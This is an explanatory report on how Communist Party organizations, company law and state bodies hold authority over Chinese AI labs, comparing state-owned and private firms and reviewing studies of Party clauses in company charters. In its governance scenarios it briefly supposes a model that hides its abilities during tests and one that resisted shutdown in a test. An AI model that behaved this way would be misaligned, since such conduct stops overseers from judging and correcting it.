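# Party committees and political authority inside Chinese AI labs and institutes

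## The Party, the state and the organizations that build AI in China

The Communist Party of China governs the country and also keeps its own organizations inside many workplaces, including technology companies and research institutes that develop artificial intelligence. A Party organization is only one source of authority over a Chinese AI lab. Owners have votes, regulators approve or block products, government bodies supervise the public and nonprofit institutes, and central commissions set national priorities. It is easy to conflate these sources. In a report on Chinese AI models, the chairmen writing for the US House Homeland Security Committee (2026) warned of technology "developed under the authority of the Chinese Communist Party". Because the Party claims leadership over everything, that description is hard to dispute and not very informative. It applies both to a lab whose Party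 members occasionally meet to study speeches and to one whose director a Party official can dismiss.

### Two parallel hierarchies

In China, the Party has its own committees at each level of government. The Congressional Research Service's *China Primer* (2026) describes the Party and government hierarchies as interlocking from Beijing down to small towns, with the Party leader outranking the government leader at every level. A provincial Party secretary outranks the governor, and a city's Party secretary outranks the mayor. The Party has 100.3 million members, about 7% of the population. The seven-person Politburo Standing Committee, under General Secretary Xi Jinping, is at the top. Its second-ranking member, Li Qiang, is also the premier and runs the State Council, the government's cabinet.

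Much of the Party's practical control comes from people who hold Party and state posts at the same time. A minister is often also the secretary of the ministry's Party committee. Such a minister reports to the premier, "but the real reporting line is the party", according to a South China Morning Post account from Li Keqiang's years as premier. State bodies also contain "Party groups", which lead them from within. The Communist Party of China's regulations on these groups, *中共中央印发《中国共产党党组工作条例》* (2019), require each group to obey the Party organization that approved its creation.

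The Party's Organization Department recruits and trains officials and assigns them to positions across Party and state. The Party chooses the leaders of all government offices and state-owned enterprises, according to *Appendix A*, a short guide to China's government structure from the Oxford Institute for Energy Studies. That list does not include private companies, whose owners ordinarily pick the chief executive. This is the main reason to treat private labs and state institutes separately.

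### From a workplace branch to the Central Committee

The Communist Party of China (2023) sets out the rules for its workplace units in its constitution, which it last revised in October 2022. Any enterprise, school, research institute or similar workplace with three or more full Party members must form a Party organization. The smallest unit is the Party branch, which directly recruits members, runs their political study and keeps discipline. The Party's trial regulations on branches, *中国共产党支部工作条例（试行）*, normally limit a branch to 50 members. A bigger workplace can have a Party committee, which heads several branches. A Party secretary leads each branch or committee and is sometimes also the manager or director of the workplace. The unit elects its secretary, but a higher-level Party organization must approve the result.

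The threshold for a Party branch is only three Party members. A company of 200 people drawn at random from the population would have about 14, so almost any sizable AI lab should meet that threshold. Having a branch is therefore very weak evidence of who runs a lab.

A Party branch in a company reports to the company's Party committee, if there is one. That committee, or the branch if there is no committee, reports to a local Party committee outside the company. For a startup, this would typically be the committee of the subdistrict, the lowest tier of city administration, which has overall leadership of the workplace units in its area. The subdistrict committee is under the district committee, then the city committee and eventually the Central Committee in Beijing.

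Lower Party bodies report on their work to higher ones and ask them for instructions. If a lower body thinks a decision does not suit local conditions, it can ask the higher body to revise it. If the higher body refuses, the lower body must carry out the decision and not object publicly, although it may appeal to the next level up. A higher body also decides whether a lower one exists, and it can transfer or appoint the lower body's leaders between that body's congresses. Only the Central Committee may decide major national policies, which would presumably include a national deadline for some AI capability.

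All of this binds Party organizations and Party members. It does not by itself give a subdistrict official a say in when a company trains a model, and a chief executive who never joined the Party is outside its chain of command.

### Who builds the models

Four kinds of organization build advanced AI in China.

Large platform companies such as Alibaba and Tencent fund AI research from their consumer internet businesses. Both invested heavily in AI in the years after 2017, partly to fit government priorities and partly for their own reasons, according to a 2025 history of Chinese AI policy from the Carnegie Endowment, a Washington think tank.

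Independent startups are younger private companies whose main product is the model. DeepSeek, which grew out of the hedge fund High-Flyer, is the best known abroad, and others include Moonshot and StepFun. Founders are the public face of these firms. CNA's *The faces behind China's AI rise* (2026), for example, profiles the people who started DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai (formerly Zhipu).

State-backed institutes do research with government support but are separate from the older academy system. The two that matter most are the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI) and the Shanghai AI Laboratory. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) reports that both also test models for dangerous abilities, but that the quality of such tests is sometimes unclear.

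National laboratories and the institutes of the Chinese Academy of Sciences are part of the state's science system. One example is the Academy's Institute of Automation, where Zeng Yi is a professor. Zeng has briefed the UN Security Council on AI risks.

Universities are separate from this scheme. They train staff for AI organizations and employ many of the country's best-known voices on AI risk, especially at Tsinghua University in Beijing. Singer and colleagues note that university presidents are generally Party officials, so research priorities tend to match national ones.

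These categories overlap. According to press reports collected in *DeepSeek Raises $12B+, Manus Lands $500M After Its Meta Split* (Peng, 2026), DeepSeek was raising at least $12 billion in October 2026 with Tencent's backing. A startup can therefore have a platform company among its owners. The categories are still useful because they start from who set up the organization and who can change its leadership.

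The four are not departments of one enterprise. Yu (2026), in *China's Approach to AI*, finds a better guide in an official slogan: the government builds the stage and enterprises put on the show. The state plans electricity, data centres, chips and the supply of graduates, and firms then compete with one another using what it has built. Yu calls this arrangement "managed pluralism". In this account, the state has a good deal of leverage over a lab through its power supply, its processors and its access to state-linked clouds, none of which depends on a Party organization in the lab.

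Government bodies also put pressure on individual firms from outside. After DeepSeek's success in early 2025, authorities in Zhejiang province reportedly began screening investors before they could meet the company's leaders, and told headhunters not to approach its staff. Some employees reportedly gave up their passports. The Carnegie Endowment interprets these steps as a sign that Beijing has come to see AI as a matter of national security. In September 2026, *China is investigating the AI labs Anthropic named* (Stan, 2026) relayed a report that China's regulator was investigating DeepSeek and Moonshot over data that may have reached Anthropic, the American AI company.

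### One word for safety and security

Chinese uses a single word, *anquan*, for both safety and security. Sheehan (2024) warns in *China’s Views on AI Safety Are Changing—Quickly* that this makes Chinese policy documents hard to interpret, because "AI *anquan*" can mean protection against catastrophic accidents, the cybersecurity of a model, or control over the political content of its answers.

The binding rules focus heavily on politics. In March 2025 the Cyberspace Administration of China, the main internet regulator, released standards that require developers to guard against 31 risks. The China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025) reports that violations of "core socialist values" head the list. Developers must also keep a bank of at least 2,000 test questions and update it every month. Companies must meet the standards and file a model with the regulator before they can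 legally launch it in China. The China Media Project asked three approved chatbots to recommend Uyghur cultural exchange programs, a topic classed as a threat to national unity in a set of sample test questions. Two of the three, from Zhipu and DeepSeek, gave a stock answer about government policy and named no program. Such lists also include risks that are not political. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, notes that a related standard it translated also covers algorithmic bias, leaks of personal information and copyright.

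A different sense of "safety" has been gaining ground in non-binding guidance. The AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0, which two bodies under the same regulator published in September 2025, covers political content alongside the misuse of AI for nuclear, biological and chemical weapons and the loss of human control over AI. It recommends "circuit breakers" for extreme situations and a control system to "ensure that humans retain the final decision-making authority". Sheehan and Singer (2025), in *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, take this as evidence of an attempt to address large-scale risks before they materialise. The China Media Project, writing two months before the framework came out, was much more sceptical of claims that Chinese and Western ideas of safety are converging. They disagree mostly about where policy is heading. Both accept that political content has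 come first in the rules companies have to follow, and the evidence for this is solid.

The regulator can keep a model off the market on *anquan* grounds, but it built that power around content. It is unclear whether it would use the same power against a model that had resisted shutdown in a test. Job titles can mislead for the same reason, since a head of *anquan* at a Chinese company may work mainly on censorship compliance.

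"Safety researcher" therefore refers here only to people who study or test whether advanced AI could cause large-scale harm or escape human control, and how to prevent it. *AI Safety in China #19*, a newsletter issue on early 2025, lists new Chinese papers on dual-use risks (abilities that serve both ordinary science and weapons), scalable oversight (ways for people to supervise systems that outperform them) and mechanistic interpretability (tracing which computations inside a model produce its behaviour). According to Sheehan, most Chinese research of this kind came from universities as of 2024, and relatively little came from the leading companies. The people most likely to find a problem therefore often work outside the organization that would have to act on it.

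### A date set from above

Senior Chinese scientists have for years discussed the dangers of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. Wen Gao, who directs a major AI lab and has lectured the Politburo on AI, co-wrote a 2021 paper arguing that a self-improving AGI would lead to catastrophe unless people developed countermeasures. At a Shanghai conference in 2024, Gao described AGI as distant, while Bowen Zhou, the director of the Shanghai AI Laboratory, called for an urgent shift of research toward safety.

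Mobilization means placing labs under a state program with assigned tasks, resources and deadlines. Ordinary Chinese industrial policy is looser. The 2017 national AI plan set 2030 as the target date for China to become a world leader in AI, which is a national goal rather than a deadline for a lab. The AI+ initiative, which promotes the use of AI across the economy, was even looser in mid-2025. The Carnegie Endowment called it "a rallying cry" and noted that it did not divide responsibilities among ministries.

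Suppose China did mobilize its labs to reach AGI by a fixed date. A few weeks before that date, safety researchers at one lab find that the model hides its abilities during tests, and they want training to stop. The director, the Party secretary, the shareholders and a ministry official may each have a view on whether to stop and risk missing the date, but whose decision would count?

An account of the Party's authority in an AI organization has to distinguish four things that people regularly confuse: a Party presence, a right to be consulted, a right to decide, and the ability to remove the person who decides.

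Presence means that a Party organization exists in the workplace, whether or not it has any authority over the work. The clearest case of presence without authority is in Party and state offices. Workplace Party organizations there oversee every member, including the chief administrator, but the Communist Party of China's constitution says they "shall not direct the work of their work units".

A right to be consulted obliges decision-makers to hear a person or body before deciding. Higher Party bodies, for instance, should normally ask a lower organization's opinion before settling an important issue that affects it, but they can disregard that opinion. China's best-known AI safety experts are in an even weaker position. They advise, often at a very high level, and the association they launched in February 2025 as China's counterpart to foreign AI safety institutes mainly represents the country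 abroad. Singer and colleagues found few signs that it would take on domestic functions such as testing models. In state-owned firms, the Party committee discusses major decisions before the board or managers take them. This rule, called prior deliberation, can amount to much more than consultation.

The Communist Party of China's *中国共产党普通高等学校基层组织工作条例* (2025), the regulations on Party organizations in higher education, require a university's Party committee to discuss and decide all major questions collectively. The president runs teaching, research and administration under the committee's leadership. If a university lab had to choose between meeting a deadline and halting work, and the choice counted as a major question, the committee would formally make the decision.

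The power to remove the person who decides can outweigh all of this. A director who knows that a ministry can appoint a replacement will consider the ministry's wishes before anyone issues an order. But this power does not always extend to the person who decides. A higher Party body can replace a private company's Party secretary, but if someone else is chief executive, that person stays. At a state-owned enterprise, the Party also chooses the head of the firm. The power of removal is also the hardest of the four to observe, because a threat that works leaves no record. Outsiders mostly have to infer it from who signed the last appointment.

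## What the rules let a Party organization do inside a company

A Party organization in a company gets its formal powers from the Party constitution and the Company Law. The constitution sets out most of these powers, because the Company Law largely refers back to it.

### The constitution and the Company Law

Article 30 of the Party constitution contains the three-member rule. Article 32, in the English version that China Daily (2023) published, gives eight tasks to every workplace Party organization, whoever owns the workplace. It should carry out Party policy, run political study, supervise its members, listen to staff, recommend talented people, recruit new members, see that everyone obeys the law and the state's financial rules, and encourage people to resist misconduct. Nothing on the list concerns budgets, products or the choice of managers. The closest item is a duty to unite staff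 "to fulfill the tasks of their work units", which implies that someone else sets those tasks.

Article 33 adds powers that depend on the kind of workplace. It has separate paragraphs for state-owned enterprises, private companies (which the Party constitution calls "non-public sector entities"), and public institutions. The rules for public institutions matter for state-backed research institutes.

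The *Company Law of the People's Republic of China* (2023), in force since July 2024, has two articles on Party organizations. Article 18, which applies to every company, provides for a Party organization in line with the Party constitution and requires the company to supply the "necessary conditions" for Party activities. In practice this means things like a meeting room, some working time and a little money. A nearly identical sentence has been in the law since 2005, so the basic duty predates Xi Jinping's leadership.

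Article 170, added in the 2023 revision, covers only state-funded companies, meaning those the state wholly owns or controls. In these companies, the Party organization plays a leadership role, studies and discusses major business matters, and supports the company's own bodies in using their legal powers. The law has no matching article for private firms. A startup that sells a small stake to a government fund does not come under Article 170, because a small stake does not give the state control.

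### State-owned firms

Under Article 33 of the Party constitution, the Party committee of a state-owned enterprise should "play a leadership role" and "discuss and decide on major issues of their enterprise". The Party added the leadership role in October 2017. Under the Company Law, however, the Party organization only studies and discusses business matters, and the company's own bodies decide them.

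The Party's trial regulations on state-owned enterprises, which date from the end of 2019, fit the two together through prior deliberation. The regulations list the business and management matters that must go to the Party committee first:

- steps to carry out central decisions and national strategy
- the company's own strategy and long-term plans
- the general direction of restructurings, asset sales and large investments
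- changes to the company's structure and its important internal rules
- major questions of workplace safety, social stability, staff rights and social responsibility

A final catch-all item covers other important matters that the committee ought to discuss. Typically, managers draft a proposal and the Party committee discusses it. The committee can support the proposal, ask for changes or oppose it. If the committee supports it, the board or the general manager then decides, depending on who has the legal power. A proposal that the committee opposes would not normally reach the board.

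On paper, the Party committee must be consulted first, and the board then makes the decision. Overlapping membership gives the committee much more influence than this suggests. Under the same regulations, one person is normally both Party secretary and chair of the board, and a general manager who belongs to the Party is deputy secretary. Other committee members can join the board or management through the usual legal procedures. The Party constitution also requires members to defer to their Party organization, so a director who loses an argument in the committee is expected to respect the result when the board meets.

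The board and the Party committee overlap only partly. The *Company Law of the People's Republic of China* requires outside directors to fill more than half the board seats in a wholly state-owned company, and these directors need not sit on its Party committee. They could in principle vote down a proposal that the committee supports. But the state body that acts as shareholder chooses most of them, so such a disagreement would probably reach it quickly.

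The Party constitution requires the committee to vote on major issues and bars any leader from deciding them alone. If the vote is nearly even, the committee should investigate further and vote again later, unless there is an emergency. In exceptional cases, it can ask the Party organization above it to decide. Party discipline commissions also send inspection teams to state-owned enterprises, and the team leaders attend relevant meetings of the firm's leading Party organization.

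Some state-owned companies are too small for a Party committee. In a subsidiary that has only a Party branch but makes its own decisions about money and staff, the branch reviews major matters collectively, and its secretary is usually the head of the firm. A small state-owned AI subsidiary could therefore have a form of prior deliberation even if it has only a handful of Party members.

Party leaders want to extend this system. In November 2026 Xi Jinping, the Party's general secretary, called for Party leadership to be better integrated into every stage of corporate governance in state-owned firms. Cai Qi, a member of the Politburo Standing Committee, told a meeting of executives from these firms that the Party should make its leadership more institutionalized and standardized and choose strong leadership teams, especially the person at the top.

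### Private firms

Under Article 33 of the Party constitution, a Party organization in a private firm implements the Party's principles and policies, and guides and oversees the firm's observance of state laws. It leads the trade union and the Communist Youth League, promotes unity among the staff and the healthy development of the business, and protects the legitimate interests of all parties. The paragraph on private firms does not use the words "discuss and decide", or even the weaker phrase about taking part in decisions on major issues that the constitution uses for Party organizations in state-owned and collective enterprises.

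The difference is easiest to see side by side.

| | State-owned firm | Private firm |
|---|---|---|
| Role in the constitution | Leads; discusses and decides major issues | Guides; oversees compliance with the law |
| Major business decisions | Must go to the Party committee first | No general right to a hearing |
| Link to the board | One person is normally both secretary and chair | None required |
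| Choice of chief executive | Party and state bodies | Owners, usually through the board |
| Trade union | Party organization leads it | Party organization leads it |

The Party constitution tells the branch to oversee the company's compliance with the law but gives it no power to issue orders, impose fines or veto decisions. A Party secretary who thinks the company is breaking the law can raise the matter with management. If that fails, the secretary can report it to the Party organization above the branch, which may pass the information to a regulator that has legal powers.

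The Party organization has more direct authority over its own members. The Party constitution lists five penalties, from a warning to expulsion, including removal from a position "within the Party". None of them removes a member from a job in a private company. Members may also leave the Party, although leaving could later hurt an ambitious employee's career. The Party organization has the most leverage when the founder or chief executive is a member, because that person has to defer to Party decisions while running the business. Knowing whether the chief executive is a Party member can therefore be more informative than knowing whether the company has a Party branch.

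The phrases "implement the Party's principles and policies" and "promote the healthy development of their enterprises" are vague enough to cover almost anything. A Party secretary could cite them when asking to join a discussion about a product launch, and the chief executive could refuse by pointing out that the words "discuss and decide" are missing. The constitution provides no way to settle this dispute inside the company.

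Owners can also give the Party organization a larger role than the rules require. For example, they can ask for its opinion or write a consultation procedure into the articles of association, the document that sets out how a company governs itself. An October 2026 article in People's Daily, the Communist Party of China's main newspaper, describes a private AI company whose Party committee met several times to discuss how to build its language model. The constitution neither requires nor forbids such discussions.

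Companies with both state and private shareholders are harder to classify. Article 170 applies if the state controls the company. Otherwise, the company's formal position is much closer to a private firm's, although the Party is now working on separate rules for such companies.

### What has tightened since 2012

In 2012 the General Office of the Central Committee issued trial guidance on Party work in private firms, and local officials began a drive to set up more Party organizations. Officials still pursue both "organizational coverage," which means that a firm has a Party organization, and "work coverage," which is looser and can mean that an outside instructor organizes some Party activity in a firm with too few Party members for a branch. The guidance described the Party organization as a political core among the staff and a political guide in the firm's development, but did not make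 it a governing body of the company.

China's securities regulator revised its governance code for listed companies in 2018. Article 5 required every listed company to have a Party organization and support its activities, in wording close to that already in the Company Law. Only state-controlled listed companies also had to put Party-building requirements into their articles of association.

A September 2020 directive from the General Office focused on business owners. It dealt with "united front" work, the Party's effort to win over influential people outside its ranks, and asked officials to train entrepreneurs, consult them and build a reliable core group. It also encouraged private firms to explore a "modern enterprise system with Chinese characteristics". In state-owned firms, that system gives the Party committee a role in governance, but the directive did not specify how much of it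 private firms should adopt. The 2023 revision of the Company Law put the same phrase into Article 1, which covers companies of every kind.

In 2023 the Party created the Central Society Work Department to guide Party-building in "emerging fields", its term for new kinds of businesses, social organizations, and workers such as couriers and ride-hailing drivers. In December 2026 Wu Hansheng, the department's first head, described in the Party newspaper People's Daily how the work is divided. Local Party committees provide overall leadership, and organization departments set the general direction. Society work departments, which also exist in provinces, cities and counties, guide the work. Industry departments promote it, and subdistricts, townships or business parks manage it locally.

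The Private Economy Promotion Law took effect in May 2025. Under it, private businesses and the people who run them should support the Party's leadership, and Party organizations in private firms give political guidance according to the Party's own rules. The law also protects the right of private firms to run their own operations. Political guidance therefore has a basis in national legislation, but the law does not specify whether that guidance or the firm's right prevails if a Party secretary and a chief executive disagree about a product.

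The most recent step was a resolution on "full and rigorous Party self-governance", which the Central Committee adopted at its fifth plenary session on 29 October 2026 (Xinhua, *Resolution of the Central Committee of the Communist Party of China*, 2026). Most of it deals with the Party's own members and officials. Huang Jianfa, a deputy head of the Party's Organization Department, presented work in emerging fields as one of six organizational tasks. In the resolution, the Party acknowledges that its coverage in these fields is still neither complete nor effective enough.

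On companies, the resolution calls for the Party to consolidate and improve its work in private firms, to treat mixed-ownership firms by category, and to strengthen its work in platform companies and technology-driven firms. Wu's article in the Communist Party of China's newspaper explains what officials are supposed to do about each group:

- For internet platforms, they should move supervision of the Party organization up a level, taking into account the company's size, its position in the industry and its social influence. A large platform's committee might then answer to a city body instead of a subdistrict.
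- For technology-driven firms, they should keep in closer contact with the company, give more guidance on Party work, and draw in leading scientists and engineers.
- For mixed-ownership firms, they should define what the Party organization does according to the shareholding structure, the industry and the way the firm operates.

None of this gives the Party organization of a private technology company a right to decide business matters, or even to hear about them first. The omission looks deliberate, because in the same article Wu asks for much more in social organizations (associations, foundations and nonprofit service institutions). There, Wu wants Party leaders and managers to hold each other's posts, and the Party organization to vet, on political grounds, changes to the charter, management rules and important activities. Some Chinese research institutes are legally nonprofit service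 institutions, so a nonprofit lab could face stricter demands than a company doing the same research.

The resolution also holds industry regulators, supervising units and local authorities accountable for Party-building in emerging fields, according to a commentary on the Communist Party of China's plans from Xinhua, the state news agency. The body that approves an AI company's product could therefore also have to answer for Party work inside the company. This may matter more than the branch itself, because a request to improve Party work is harder to ignore when it comes from an office that can delay a launch.

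Wu writes that emerging fields have many organizations and potential risks, but that the Party has few resources or effective means of influence there. He wants officials to revise the relevant rules quickly or fill the gaps in them. So far, the tightening has brought more Party organizations, closer supervision of them, and more attention to owners and leading engineers. The formal division of power inside a private company has changed little since 2012, but new rules could change it.

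### How many firms have a Party organization

Official coverage figures vary a great deal, mainly because they measure different things. In the best-known one, the Organization Department reported that 1.88 million private firms, or 73.1% of the total, had Party organizations at the end of 2017. That percentage implies a total of about 2.6 million. The market regulator had about 27 million private enterprises on its register at the time, which would put the share at only about 7%. The department evidently left most small firms out of its total.

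Later bulletins counted Party organizations instead of firms. The department reported about 1.53 million of them in enterprises at the end of 2021. That equals about 3% of the number of private enterprises registered that year, but the total includes organizations in state-owned enterprises, so the share of private firms with their own Party organization must have been lower.

More recent figures give only a rough upper limit on the share of private firms with a Party organization. In November 2026 the Communist Party of China had more than 5 million primary Party organizations, including those in villages, schools, government offices and hospitals as well as companies. According to another Xinhua article on the Party's business policy, published in August 2026, China had more than 61 million registered private enterprises. Even if each Party organization were in a different private firm,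 fewer than one firm in ten would have one, and the real share is certainly far smaller. The larger total of 185 million private businesses in May 2025 is not useful here because it includes market stalls and other one-person trades.

Joint organizations complicate the count further. In May 2025, officials in the Haishu district of Ningbo, a port city in Zhejiang province, set up a single Party committee for the cross-border e-commerce industry, according to People's Daily, the Party's newspaper. The local trade association has more than 350 member companies. The committee's secretary, Cai Jingquan, said they had not built branches firm by firm. All seven committee members are Party members who own or run leading companies in the industry. Depending on the definition, an official could report this as one Party organization or as Party work in hundreds of firms.

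None of the national figures is very informative about AI labs, most of which should meet the three-member threshold. The 73% figure is probably closer to their situation than the 7% one.

### The same delay in two companies

Suppose a company has promised to deliver an AI model for hospitals on 1 June. In April, its testers find that the model sometimes invents drug doses, and the head of testing asks for a three-month delay. The hospitals are impatient and the delay would be expensive.

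If the company is state-owned, the general manager must decide whether the delay counts as a major matter. Delaying a small product probably would not, so the general manager could postpone it without going to the Party committee. But if the model is part of a national health program, or the delay would upset the company's annual plan, the proposal goes to the committee. The head of testing may present the findings but can vote only if he or she is on the committee. If the committee supports the delay, the board or the general manager then approves it, and several of the same people take part in both decisions.

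If the committee wants to keep the June date, the board can still legally postpone it. The chair would have to go against a committee that he or she leads as Party secretary, and the general manager would be in a similar position as deputy secretary. An outside director could object. More likely, the general manager would withdraw the proposal or go back to the committee with a shorter delay. The committee could also consult the Party organization above it, whose decision it would have to carry out.

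In a private company, the head of testing takes the same findings to the chief executive. If the articles of association leave product dates to management, the chief executive can decide that afternoon. If the articles require board approval, the directors vote. Nobody has to tell the Party secretary, who may learn about the delay only when everyone else does.

If the chief executive insists on delivering in June, the secretary can still warn that selling a faulty medical product would break the law, since overseeing compliance is part of the secretary's duty. The secretary can also encourage Party members on the engineering team to fix the fault faster, or report the problem to the subdistrict. A secretary who is also a vice-president or director has a say in that role. But if the chief executive has chosen to delay, and the secretary would rather keep the June date to please local officials,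 the Party's rules give the secretary no way to block the decision.

A private company that promised to hear its Party organization's views might still be unable to undo a delay agreed without doing so. Under Article 11 of the *Company Law of the People's Republic of China*, a company bears the consequences of what its legal representative, who is a director or manager, does in its name. It cannot use limits in its own articles of association against an outsider who acted in good faith. If the chief executive is the legal representative and signs an agreement with the hospitals for a new delivery date, the company is bound by that date as long as the hospitals acted in good faith.

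## What Party organizations do in technology and AI companies

A Party organization in a private company formally has little say over the business, but its practical role is harder to establish. It might pass on commands from the Party, help the company show loyalty in return for access to officials, or mostly provide services to staff. The evidence best supports the exchange of loyalty for access. The main exception is on platforms that carry news or users' posts, where Party organizations appear to have some influence over who moderates content.

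### Three accounts of their influence

Officials could use a company's Party organization to direct the company without relying on legal powers. For example, a city official who wants a product withdrawn can ask the company's Party secretary, who is often a senior manager and can act on the request without telling anyone where it came from. Ma (2024), in *"Informal Regulation" of Private Internet Firms in China Through Party-Building*, cites an official 2021 count of 722 important internet firms. All had a Party organization, and in 76.7% a senior manager was also the Party secretary. These organizations report to local Party committees, including new ones for the internet sector. The head of an internet-sector committee also runs the local cyberspace administration, which regulates online content, and is a deputy head of the local propaganda department. A suggestion from the Party can therefore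 come from someone who can also punish the company, and it need not leave a written record.

The loyalty account explains Party organizations by the company's interests. Hosting one is a small burden, and officials may notice if a well-known company has none. Ma describes several benefits for participating companies: closer contact with policymakers, simpler procedures for bank loans, and recommendations for seats in legislative and advisory bodies. If companies mainly want these benefits, they will probably accept visible but minor commitments and avoid any that restrict their managers.

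By one account, Party organizations spend most of their time on ordinary problems. Ma Li, a professor at the Party's central school, argues in Xinhua's *The Party in action* (2026) that much of Party bodies' local work consists of coordinating services, although people tend to see these bodies in political terms. Such work could still be useful to the Party, because an organization that helps young engineers can recruit them and hear their complaints, even if it never discusses the company's products.

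One Party organization could do all of this. The accounts lead to different expectations mainly when a company and Party officials want different things. If Party organizations transmit commands, there should be cases where a company gave up something valuable because its Party organization asked, without a regulator forcing it to. Such cases would be hard to find even if they were common, because neither the company nor the Party has much reason to publicize them.

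### What listed companies wrote into their charters

In 2015 the Party began requiring state-owned companies to write its role into their charters. The policy did not apply to private companies, so those that also did this acted without a formal obligation. Lin and Milhaupt (2021), in *Party Building or Noisy Signaling*, examined all 3,446 nonfinancial companies listed in Shanghai or Shenzhen. They used software to search company disclosures from 2015 to 2018 for clauses about the Party, checked the matches by hand, and recorded which of ten model clauses each company had adopted.

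About 90% of the state-owned companies amended their charters (903 of 1,008). Among private companies, 143 of 2,438 did so, or 5.9%. The clauses they chose differed a great deal. The table gives the share of amending companies that adopted each clause. (For this breakdown, Lin and Milhaupt count 901 state-owned and 145 private companies.)

| Clause | State-owned | Private |
|---|---|---|
| Company sets up a Party organization | 99.7% | 98.6% |
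| Company pays for Party activities | 90.3% | 80.0% |
| Board consults the Party committee before major decisions | 74.4% | 36.6% |
| Managers consult the Party committee before major decisions | 41.4% | 13.8% |
| Party can nominate directors and managers | 65.9% | 22.8% |
| Top executives also sit on the Party committee | 58.3% | 25.5% |
| Chair of the board is also Party secretary | 34.3% | 4.8% |

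Most private companies that amended their charters adopted only the symbolic clauses, as the loyalty account predicts. A promise to have a Party organization and pay for its activities mostly repeats what the law already requires, but it lets a company put its support for the Party on record.

A more serious clause commits the board to consulting the Party committee before important decisions, which is close to the prior deliberation of state-owned firms. About 53 private companies adopted it, only about 2% of those in the sample. Lin and Milhaupt regard these clauses as a threat to the independence of private boards because they give Party representatives a formal opportunity to comment.

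Political connections help explain which private companies amended their charters. Lin and Milhaupt counted a company as connected if its chief executive or at least one director had held a government or Party post of a certain rank. Of the private companies that amended their charters, 64% were connected, compared with 47% of those that did not. With other characteristics held constant, connected companies were almost three percentage points more likely to amend their charters, a large difference relative to the average of 5.9%. But connections were only weakly related to whether a company gave its Party committee a role in decisions, and this relationship disappeared when they measured connections differently.

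Some findings fit the loyalty account less well. Large private companies that amended their charters chose a similar mix of clauses to state-owned companies, while small ones mostly chose symbolic clauses. The largest AI companies might therefore accept more Party authority than the averages suggest.

Officials also took the exercise seriously. In January 2017, outside shareholders at Tianjin Real Estate Development, a state-owned company, kept the Party's proposed amendment from getting the two-thirds vote it needed. The state's shareholding agency then temporarily suspended such votes at companies where the state owned less than two-thirds of the shares. The Tianjin proposal passed almost unanimously in May.

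A charter is also an imperfect guide to how a company behaves. A board required to consult its Party committee can do so every month without ever changing a decision, and a company with no such clause can routinely follow its Party secretary's advice. To measure how a charter amendment affects decisions, researchers would have to compare, for example, companies' hiring and investments before and after it. State-owned companies are the obvious ones to study because so many of them amended their charters within a few years, but the results might not apply well to a startup whose founder controls the votes.

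The sample also leaves out most of the companies that matter for AI. Alibaba, Tencent and Baidu trade in Hong Kong or New York, and the leading startups either did not exist by 2018 or had not listed. Companies registered outside China may be more resistant to political interference. Chen and Lin (2021) found that managers had been unwilling to accept it, especially in those companies. Companies that did add Party clauses generally accepted some interference in organization or management but were less willing to accept control over personnel.

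This could matter for AI startups because several began with a parent company registered abroad, and some are now moving it to China. According to WireScreen's *Built and Owned* (2026), a report on the ownership of five leading startups, StepFun gave up its foreign structure in April 2026 and Moonshot was reportedly considering doing the same. Chen and Lin's finding suggests that these companies could become somewhat easier to persuade, although neither case is evidence that they have.

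### Alibaba, Tencent and other internet firms

Ma looked for Party organizations in the top 100 Chinese internet firms of 2020, as ranked by an industry association and a government research centre. Only 18 of the firms mentioned Party work on their websites, so Ma searched news reports for the others. After excluding 11 state-owned firms, Ma found Party organizations in 76 of the remaining 89. Fifty-seven of these firms had formed their first one in 2013 or later, after Xi Jinping became Party leader, and many of them had operated for years without one.

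All of the top 30 firms had a Party organization. The 13 firms for which Ma found no public information were mostly lower in the ranking and seldom published content. They included data-centre operators, recruitment sites and a logistics firm. Smaller companies that offered online games or other content usually had a Party organization. Ma concludes that a firm's type of business predicts its participation better than its size does, because local officials care most about firms that can influence public opinion. By the same reasoning, officials would probably pay more attention to a company with a popular chatbot than to one that sells models to factories.

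Ma agrees that these Party organizations cannot make daily business decisions, but argues that their influence has grown since 2012, especially over staffing. They can recommend Party members for management and technical jobs. At 37 Interactive Entertainment, an online gaming firm, 46% of senior managers were Party members. This figure is weak evidence of influence over staffing, because the Party may have recruited people who were already managers. This happened at Yuewen, an online reading platform, where the new Party organization prioritized recruiting the firm's co-founder and chief editor.

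The microblogging platform Sina Weibo is a better example of influence over a company's work. It created a Party committee in 2015 under pressure from Party bodies in Beijing, and placed Party members as content moderators. The Party expected them to be more diligent than other employees in limiting harmful posts. If this account is right, Party pressure affected who did an important job inside a private company. But the job concerned political content, which regulators already controlled closely, so the case is not good evidence that a Party committee could redirect a research program.

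The signs that Party work brings access are clearer. At the start of 2020, the Party committee for Shenzhen's internet sector recommended 17 entrepreneurs for legislative and advisory bodies. The cybersecurity company 360 started a Party organization in 2011, and its head, Zhou Hongyi, joined the national advisory body in 2018, although Zhou belongs to one of China's small permitted parties, not the Communist Party. In 2022 Zhou used the seat to propose digital security services for Chinese cities, a market in which 360 would have an advantage. Ma contrasts this with Doctor Peng, a data-services firm with no known Party work, whose chief executive has never had such a seat. But 360 is also much better known, so the comparison cannot show how much the Party organization helped.

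Alibaba's experience shows how limited the benefits of having a Party organization are. The company set up a Party branch in 2000, soon after its founding, and had 3,300 Party members by 2018. Its co-founder Jack Ma was also a member. In October 2020 he publicly criticized China's financial regulators. About two weeks later, the securities regulator halted a share sale by Alibaba's financial affiliate, Ant, that would have raised an estimated $37 billion. In 2021 regulators also fined Alibaba about 18 billion yuan, a record, for monopolistic practices.

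Two decades of Party work did not protect Alibaba once it had a serious conflict with the leadership. The company's Party committee may have passed on warnings beforehand, but the authorities did not need it to stop the share sale, because a regulator could do so openly and did.

Less is documented about Tencent and Baidu. Baidu had a Party branch by 2005, which became a committee in 2011. Ma found that all of the country's top 30 internet firms had a Party organization, which includes Tencent. Ma also identifies Tencent founder Pony Ma and Baidu founder Robin Li as Party members. These facts establish a Party presence and possible personal ties, but they don't show what either committee does when managers decide how to train or release a model.

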